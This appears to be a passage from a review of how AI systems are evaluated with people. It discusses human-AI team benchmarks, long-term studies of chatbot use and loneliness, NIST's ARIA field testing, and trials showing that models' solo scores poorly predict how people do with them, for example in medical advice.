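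For the top tier, Kulveit and colleagues outline a pilot in software engineering. Participants would work on real issues, such as reported bugs, from open-source projects. The pilot would compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and the two working at different times. The researchers would record how many issues each condition resolved, the quality of the code, the time taken, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions.

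The proposed pilot would also test people without AI on separate problems before and after the session. These tests would show whether a developer fixed more bugs with AI but learned less from doing so. Practice alone can improve scores, so any change would need to be compared with the change among people who had worked without AI. The pilot has no results yet.

In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), 45 computer science students and recent graduates each attempted four programming tasks, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They passed 18.9% of the tasks alone and 31.1% with Copilot, or about 17 and 28 out of 90. Copilot passed 0.67% on its own, so the gain and the synergy were both about 12 percentage points.

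AI alone scored very low partly because Luo and colleagues accepted only tasks that leading models almost always failed. They also added tedious work to make the tasks inefficient for people without AI. Their study therefore shows that pairs can solve problems neither partner usually solves alone, but not how often such problems come up in ordinary programming.

### The cost, and the overlap with an older field

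Kulveit and colleagues accept that studies with people are slow and expensive. Their main reply is that most versions of a model would never reach the top tier. They also suggest sharing platforms between research groups and recruiting the public, as the leaderboard LMArena does. LMArena is a limited precedent, though, because it asks people to compare chatbots' answers, which takes much less time and skill than fixing software.

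They would also use simulated people for early screening but not at the top tier, because current simulations probably underrepresent the tiredness, emotions, biases and variety of real users.

Finding people for the baseline may become harder too, because programmers who have never worked with AI are becoming scarce. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, compares today's software engineers to steel made after the atomic tests of the 1940s and 1950s. That steel contains traces of radioactive material, so makers of sensitive instruments salvage older steel from sunken ships. Someone who normally works with AI may do worse without it than a programmer who never had it, which would make the gain from AI look larger.

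Another objection is that this is simply human-computer interaction research, which already has tested ways to measure trust and mental effort. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those methods rely on surveys, trained observers or asking people to think aloud, and would be impractical for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. Evaluators would need to infer something like trust from session records, and then show that the inference was accurate.

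This is a fair account of what is missing, but it also means that much of the objection is correct. Until those automatic measures are validated, anyone building a team benchmark will have to use the older field's methods or measure only results that are easy to score. Kulveit and colleagues expect good team benchmarks to give researchers a reason to solve the problem. That may happen, but developers could also start optimising for a measure of trust before anyone knows whether it works.

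### When the AI does better alone

A more basic objection is that scoring the pair serves no purpose once the AI is better by itself. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can then improve their results by following the AI every time, so it is unclear why they should be involved at all, except for legal or ethical reasons.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this precise with a mathematical model. Let τ_A be the AI's capability and λ the overlap between what the person and the AI know. When the overlap is large, the pair can beat both members only if:

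τ_aug(λ) < τ_A < τ_auto(λ)

Below the first threshold, people lose more by misusing the AI's advice than they gain from it. Above the second, the AI does better alone. If λ is less than one half, even a weak AI helps and only the upper threshold applies. The range between the thresholds narrows as the person's knowledge overlaps more with the AI's, so a person who knows different things from the AI can stay useful for longer as the AI improves. This result is theoretical, and the thresholds for a real job would have to come from experiments.

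Luo and colleagues accept that the need for a person depends on the model, and that better models will solve some of the benchmark's tasks alone. They see this as a reason to repeat the test, because the scores would then track where people still add something. This seems right as long as evaluators keep the same tasks. If they replaced every task that an AI learned to solve, the results would always show that people were needed.

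Pair scores would also remain useful where the law requires a person to make the decision. In the example with scores of 60, 80 and 75, the person has to stay, and the 5-point gap between the pair and the AI alone shows how much the pair could improve if the person handled the AI's advice well. But where no person is required and the AI reliably does better alone on everything that matters, the pair's task score is a weak argument for keeping a person involved.

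Measuring what happens to the person matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. A pupil still needs to learn algebra even though an AI can solve every problem in the textbook. An AI tutor that raised the pair's homework marks but left the pupil unable to solve an equation would have failed.

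## The case for following people in everyday use

An AI tutor can raise a pupil's homework marks in a day, but it may take a term for the pupil's own algebra skills to weaken. Dependence and loneliness can also build up slowly. Some researchers therefore argue that AI should be judged by what happens to people who use it in their normal lives, because a one-hour study is too short to reveal these effects.

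A one-hour test can also overestimate an AI's lasting appeal and miss users' growing attachment to it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants after every conversation how engaging the AI was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week over the same month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

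One reason to run long studies is to find out which effects accumulate. In the trial of flattering AI, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people's greater willingness to ask the AI for personal advice emerged early and persisted. Of the ratings participants gave after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the AI increased over the three weeks.

### Logs, repeated surveys and diaries

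Chat logs are the largest source of evidence about everyday use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to check over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, adding anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 on a given day and tracking them from then on.

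Phang and colleagues analysed roughly 6,000 heavy users, most of whom rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. As with Anthropic's logs, it was unclear whether the model was responsible for the rise or something had happened in those people's lives.

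Researchers can learn more about people's lives by surveying the same people repeatedly. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and AI companions, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for earlier companionship use. Those who kept up more intensive use also reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

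A repeated survey can show that one thing came before another, which a single survey can't. Zhang and colleagues' survey does this only partly, because they measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later wellbeing in the same follow-up, so they can't tell which of the three changed first. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to a chatbot. Only 37% of the original participants answered the follow-up, and the others may have fared differently.

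Diaries and experience sampling record what happens between surveys. In a diary study, people write a short entry every day or so. In experience sampling, they answer a few brief questions at set or random times, often on their phones. Most people can report how many others they spoke to today more accurately than how many they spoke to in the past month, and daily answers show whether a change was sudden or gradual. But frequent questions can alter the behaviour they are meant to record. Someone who has to report every evening how many people they talked to may start making more phone calls.

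### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

The OpenAI and MIT project also included a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine combinations. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study.

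On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised less. Fang and colleagues can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the holidays or the season could have had the same effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app for students, illustrates why a control group matters. Part of the app's benefit was to protect some positive feelings from declining. Without a control group, the researchers might have seen those feelings hold steady and concluded that the app did nothing. (It had no detectable effect on negative feelings.)

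In the ChatGPT trial, participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Lonely people may have sought more conversation, or something else may have caused both.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which helps separate the effect of use from that of earlier loneliness. Phang and colleagues also found that initial sociability was only weakly correlated with later use (−0.09), accounting for less than 1% of its variation. But this adjustment can't account for events during the month. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up in the second week, which raises their loneliness by half a point and leads them to talk to the chatbot for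 12 minutes a day. The other 80 talk to it for 5 minutes a day, and their loneliness doesn't change. Heavier use will still be associated with increased loneliness after the adjustment, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

The two halves of the project show how usage data can mislead when people choose voice or text for themselves. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when Fang and colleagues assigned voice or text at random, text conversations contained the most emotional signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. A developer with only the logs might have concluded instead that voice draws people into emotional conversations.

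The trial supports the claim that the engaging voice caused people to spend more time with ChatGPT. They used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. The evidence that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users is weaker, because that analysis adjusted for time spent. Six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group, but someone who types to a chatbot for that long is keener than most of the text group. Comparing the two therefore loses some of the protection that random assignment provides.

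### Paying people to stop using AI

To learn whether AI use itself affects people, researchers have to change how much people use it. Giving a chatbot to people who have never had one shows its effect only on new users. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop for a while. Economists had already used this design to study Facebook.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues published the results of such an experiment in November 2026 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). They recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

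About 84% of these people said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected. Since the group wasn't mainly looking for company, if AI made them lonelier, a likely reason is that it replaced small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

Participants filled in five surveys, from just before the experiment to the end of the two weeks, and eleven short daily questionnaires. The table gives the difference between the groups' changes, in standard deviations of the pre-experiment scores.

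| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after resuming | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people interacted with each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
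| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The daily questionnaires showed a trend that the surveys could have missed. The average difference between the groups in time spent socialising was not significant, but it grew steadily over the fortnight (p < 0.001), as did the difference in the number of people they interacted with (p = 0.004). Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

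When they asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices. Part of the effect may therefore come from less screen time, which people might also have achieved by giving up some other app.

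### How much weight the experiment can bear

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a normal curve, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The estimate is also imprecise. If the p-values are two-sided, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.19 to −0.01 during the experiment and −0.30 to −0.03 at the follow-up. The intervals overlap so much that there is little reason to think the effect grew after people went back to AI.

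Neither p-value would meet the 0.005 threshold proposed for new causal claims about AI, so by that standard the loneliness result is suggestive. The widening gaps in social contact do meet the threshold, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger for a change in behaviour than for a change in loneliness.

But both depend on self-report. Although the researchers could detect a forbidden message to ChatGPT, they had to take people's word for how many friends they had seen. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI. Someone who expects two weeks without AI to make them more sociable may call a friend because of that expectation, or remember the week's conversations more generously. Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to give up AI for one day partly to reduce this problem, though everyone could still tell one day from fourteen. If participants were simply giving the answers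 they thought the researchers wanted, they might also have reported better moods, but they didn't.

Dropout is another concern. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Money may explain the difference, because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured. Other problems would have made the effect look smaller. For example, 19% of the fourteen-day participants who completed the final survey had broken the rules at least once.

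Only 442 people answered the follow-up, and those who had stopped using AI for fourteen days reported still using it less than the control group. Their lower loneliness may therefore reflect continued lighter use as well as the original break. However, ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

Two other results help assess whether harm builds up over time. Stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer (p = 0.021), as one would expect if AI gradually displaced human contact. But people chose when to start, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. People who used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping. This counts somewhat against the idea that heavy daily use causes loneliness, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

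The experiment also provides little evidence about loss of skill. At the follow-up, people who had stopped for fourteen days felt more competent than the control group did, but Zhao and colleagues did not test what they could do. To find out whether AI users lose skills, researchers would have to give them the same kind of task without AI at the beginning and end of a long trial.

OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants. Zhao and colleagues had decided to study ChatGPT before they received the money, and they state that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The experiment seems to be decent evidence that a two-week break slightly reduces loneliness in people like the participants. It doesn't show that they would have been less lonely if they had never started using AI, and people who couldn't bear two weeks without it would not have signed up.

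### Field testing in NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to include everyday use in official testing. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing for the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts to check whether a system can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the system break its rules. In field testing, people use the system for an ordinary purpose, then report on the experience.

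*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's diet or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A plot spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. The red teaming took place in September and October 2024 (*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025).

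Field testers could exchange as many messages as they liked. Afterwards, they rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Trained annotators also labelled conversations from all three levels for problems such as broken rules and outdated information. NIST (2025) combined the labels and ratings into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier:

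| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because each covers a different system doing a different task. Within a row, the three levels can give different results. The meal planner looked riskiest with fixed prompts and least risky with ordinary users, while the television guide showed the reverse. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest several explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed mistakes that annotators caught, the model may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. One prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few real users would request.

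The pilot was too small to show which of these explanations is right. Greenberg and colleagues had ratings from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, report no margins of error, and warn against using the scores to rank models. The field testing was also limited as a study of everyday use. People carried out assigned tasks and answered questions straight afterwards, so the pilot could not detect dependence or any other effect that takes weeks to develop. In an earlier design document, NIST had expected a "large number of human interactions" to reveal how often AI helped or harmed people, and which people it affected.

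ARIA has not visibly moved beyond the pilot. NIST published the pilot report in November 2025, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, still listed ARIA among the agency's research. The programme's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, has documents only from the first round. In July 2026, NIST announced a separate programme in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). That programme scores models on data their developers haven't seen, which addresses leaked test questions but involves no users.

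*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further and proposes a system called FRAME, which would track a panel of people through repeated sessions and record how effects accumulate. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that such work needs permanent testing centres, because field tests require both working AI systems and the safeguards of research on human subjects, and no existing institution is set up to provide both for this purpose.

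### Who can see the records

Phang and colleagues could analyse 3 million conversations because the work was led by employees of OpenAI, which holds the logs. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same data, and a company can decide which questions its staff ask and which answers they publish.

Public chat datasets are a poor substitute for following people over time. They contain conversations from people who agreed to share them, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night may be among the least willing to do so. These datasets also can't show how a person changed unless they link that person's conversations, which makes the person easier to identify.

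Even inside a company, privacy limits what researchers can learn. Because nobody at OpenAI read the conversations, Phang and colleagues couldn't find out what had happened in unusual cases. ChatGPT also didn't collect some basic facts they wanted to adjust for, such as gender. Over 4,000 people responded to their survey, but the researchers could compare answers with conversations for only around 400, partly because the classifiers handled only English.

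A company could avoid relying on volunteers by changing the model for a random sample of its users without telling them. Phang and colleagues reject this for experiments on emotional wellbeing and think users should be informed and opt in. That seems right, but it means the people in any ethical experiment will differ somewhat from those in the logs.

Researchers can rely less on companies by asking participants for their own records, as Zhao and colleagues did. Their browser extension checked for ChatGPT use across each person's devices, and OpenAI was not involved in collecting the data. This approach works for a few hundred consenting adults over several weeks. It is harder over a year because people change phones, switch to other chatbots or lose interest, and developers may have replaced the model that the researchers set out to test.

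## Do a model's solo scores predict how people do with it?

Testing a model by itself can take hours, while a trial with people takes weeks and a follow-up study can take a year. If a model's solo scores predicted how well people would do with it, developers could skip most of the slower studies. Solo scores might predict which of two models would serve people better, or how well people would do with a given model. The evidence for the second kind of prediction is much weaker.

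### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they were ill and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

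Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming every medical condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the list of conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' combined list. They randomly gave each person GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. Those given no chatbot were the control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

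The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
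| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models had far more relevant information than their users came away with, and a search engine seems to have helped people at least as much.

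### Where the right answers went missing

GPT-4o scored 29 percentage points lower in its conversations with participants than when it answered alone, and the participants' final answers scored at least another 31 points below the conversations.

To explain the first loss, Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. One person with symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). He added that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

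Two participants were given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both replies. GPT-4o told the first participant to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider painkillers, and told the second to go to the emergency room. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. The first participant left out a medically important detail, but GPT-4o could have asked about it.

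Other mistakes clearly came from the models. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Part of the first loss may come from the comparison itself. The researchers asked the models directly to name relevant conditions, while participants could ask anything they liked. A model asked "Could this be related to stress?" may never list other conditions, even if it could.

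The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some judged the suggestions by how the model came across, including one who said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them.

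Command R+'s results show that performance at one stage can be a poor guide to performance at the next. Of the three models, it was the worst at naming conditions on its own. It mentioned them most often in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. With only three models, this could be chance, but a developer who graded the transcripts would have picked Command R+ as the most helpful.

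### Exam scores and their limits

Developers often cite medical exam questions as evidence that a model can give medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Each question mentioned a condition in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the accuracy of the people using it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests that replaced the participants with simulated patients didn't predict the participants' results well either.

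Noise accounts for some of this. Only six exam questions matched the tinnitus scenario, and with so few, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 19 points. Errors that large would weaken any correlation, but they can't explain why the models' exam scores were so much higher than their users' scores in nearly every comparison.

The trial has other limits. The participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain. Low effort would help explain why people using the models did worse than the models alone, but it is a weaker explanation for why they did worse than the control group, who were paid the same for the same scenarios. The written scenarios also spared participants from having to notice their own symptoms, which may have made the task easier than real life.

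The trial's most obvious limit is the age of its three models. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and those models are far behind the ones available in late 2026. One of the researchers writes in a Gavi article, *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. That may be true, but as of early December 2026 no published trial appears to have repeated the comparison between solo and assisted accuracy with people and 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed.

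Recent studies with people measure other outcomes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults through its health app. People who used the agent were more likely to feel prepared, and clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive. Neither result shows whether users understood their condition better, or how much of the model's knowledge they received. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied doctors, who know much better than most patients what information to give a model.

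Tests without people give some idea of whether the first loss would still occur with newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients whose first messages were vague. One patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication.

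A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice eliminated the premature advice in all 12 conversations, which suggests that developers could easily fix part of the problem. But it didn't reliably bring out the decisive facts, since only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The test used only four scripts, each run once per model, so it shows that the instruction can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

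A patient's style of speech may affect a model's diagnosis less than it once did. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) bases its finding on 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But patients can still forget to mention important details, such as the sudden onset of a headache, whatever their style of speech.

### When the exam understates the model

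The solo scores so far have overestimated how well people do with a model, but solo scores can also underestimate it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways and found that the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people don't use the tool this way, because it is designed for follow-up questions.

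As in an exam, the tool in that test had to pick one of four letters, use only the information given and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these rules mattered. In their first study, five models answered 17 new scenarios twice, once under the exam rules and once in free text, with the scenarios written as a patient's messages. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% with the patient-style messages (p = 0.015).

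In one asthma case, the answer format greatly changed how often some models were right. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but it recommended emergency care, the correct answer, all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct answers to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The overall advantage disappeared when the researchers used the 60 original cases, with six models. This second study also separated the wording of the case from the form of the answer:

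| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam rules | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% |

In the second study, scores were slightly lower than on the exam when patient-style messages allowed free-text answers (p = 0.020), and slightly higher when the same messages required a letter choice (p = 0.023). This study is the fairer test of the original result because it used the original cases and changed fewer things at once. It supports the narrow claim that the format can move a score in either direction, but not the general claim that exams understate what models can do.

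Some of the change in scores came from converting free-text answers back into letters. On the four cases behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time under the exam rules and 50% of the time in free text. In all of those free-text failures, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day. Graders had to record this as "within 24–48 hours" because the only other close option on the scale was the emergency department. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further check or symptom pointed that way. A single-message test can't score any reply a real patient might make to that advice.

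In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the effect in the internal activity of three small open models. While the models processed a case, this activity distinguished emergencies from other cases about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker when the model picked an answer letter. Multiple choice hurt the smallest model and seemed to help the other two, so developers have no simple way to correct an exam score for this effect.

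None of these triage experiments involved participants. The researchers wrote the patient-style messages to include every fact in the original case, whereas real patients may leave some out. The studies are good evidence that exam scores can misrepresent a model's ability, but they can't show that people would get more out of the model than its scores suggest.

### Benchmark questions as conversations

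Medicine might be an unusually hard subject to discuss with a chatbot. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 396 maths, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed the data from this experiment. Participants used either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also collected 50 solo answers per question from each model.

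When the model could reply only with a letter, its solo accuracy differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer freely, which is a more realistic test, so about half of the apparent gap came from the exam format.

The free-text scores still poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, so the model's accuracy accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in users' accuracy. Small samples can't explain this, because even with the noise in the data, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if people had reproduced the model's performance. Taking into account how well people did on each question without the model raised the correlation to 0.63 at most.

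GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on its own and also did better with people, but its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the AI and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. A developer could have used the solo scores to pick the better model, but would have greatly overestimated how much that choice would help users.

In a study by Chang and colleagues, only 34% of conversations looked like the benchmark, with a user who passed on the question almost word for word, a model that answered it and a user who submitted that answer. The study also examined more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related question instead or left out a crucial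 detail.

For comparison, the figures from the medical trial imply that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in at least 48% of the cases where its user failed to name one. Accepting one answer to a maths problem is probably easier than choosing among several possible illnesses.

Users' prompting also helped the model. On questions that GPT-4o almost never got right alone, about half of the successful conversations included a correct answer from the model. With AI, people corrected 54% of the answers they had first got wrong and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. These results look far more encouraging than the medical trial's, but people working alone in ChatBench were not supposed to use outside help, while the medical control group could use search engines.

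Two models with equal solo scores may also differ in how much their knowledge overlaps with the person's. Suppose a person can answer 60 of 100 questions and each of two models can answer 80. If the first model's 20 mistakes are all on questions the person can't answer either, the pair can't get more than 80 right. If the second model's mistakes are all on questions the person can answer, the pair could in principle get all 100. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that the benefit also depends on how the person combines the AI's evidence with their own, which a solo score doesn't measure either.

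### Thirteen models at work

ChatBench tested two models and the medical trial tested three, too few to show how assisted performance changes as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested 13. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either alone or with one of the models, and experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, they also graded what the models produced without a person.

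The models' solo grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, with no detectable relationship between their grades and the model's training computing power (p ≈ 0.85). People improved on a weak model's draft, which scored about 3.5, but those using the strongest models handed in worse work than the models would have produced alone.

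Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. That fits the result, although the bonus began at a grade of 5, so the average participant stopped too early to earn it. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, so models with better solo scores may have helped people work faster without improving the quality of their work.

The experiment behind the flat line could have missed a small upward trend. If the groups were equal, each model had fewer than 40 participants, and only some of them did the relevant tasks. The result may also not hold for today's agents, because participants used a plain text chatbot with few tools, and agents can do much more of a job without a person rewriting the output.

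An earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found the opposite for translation. Among 300 professional translators, a tenfold increase in the model's training compute raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and made the work 12.3% faster. Translators can give the model the entire source text, so perhaps less information is lost when they hand it the task. But consultants could also paste in much of their material, so this is at best part of the explanation.

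### Does a more perceptive model help?

If the problem is that users leave things out, a model that is better at guessing what they mean might help. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others think, want or feel theory of mind. Developers usually test for it with multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as one where a character looks for an object that somebody moved while they were away. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four techniques that raise scores on such tests also improve conversations. Two of the techniques used prompts and two used further training, and the base models were again GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

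In simulated conversations based on ChatBench, no technique produced a significant improvement. The best raised overall accuracy by 0.25 points and the worst lowered it by 1.76. The techniques did no better on coding or document editing. They did raise GPT-4o's scores for emotional support, from 7.37 to 7.58 on one benchmark, but further training lowered Llama's ethics scores.

The researchers then asked 100 people to discuss a personal problem, such as a crisis at work, and rank anonymous replies from the different versions over three rounds. The versions with extra theory of mind did not rank significantly higher with either GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94).

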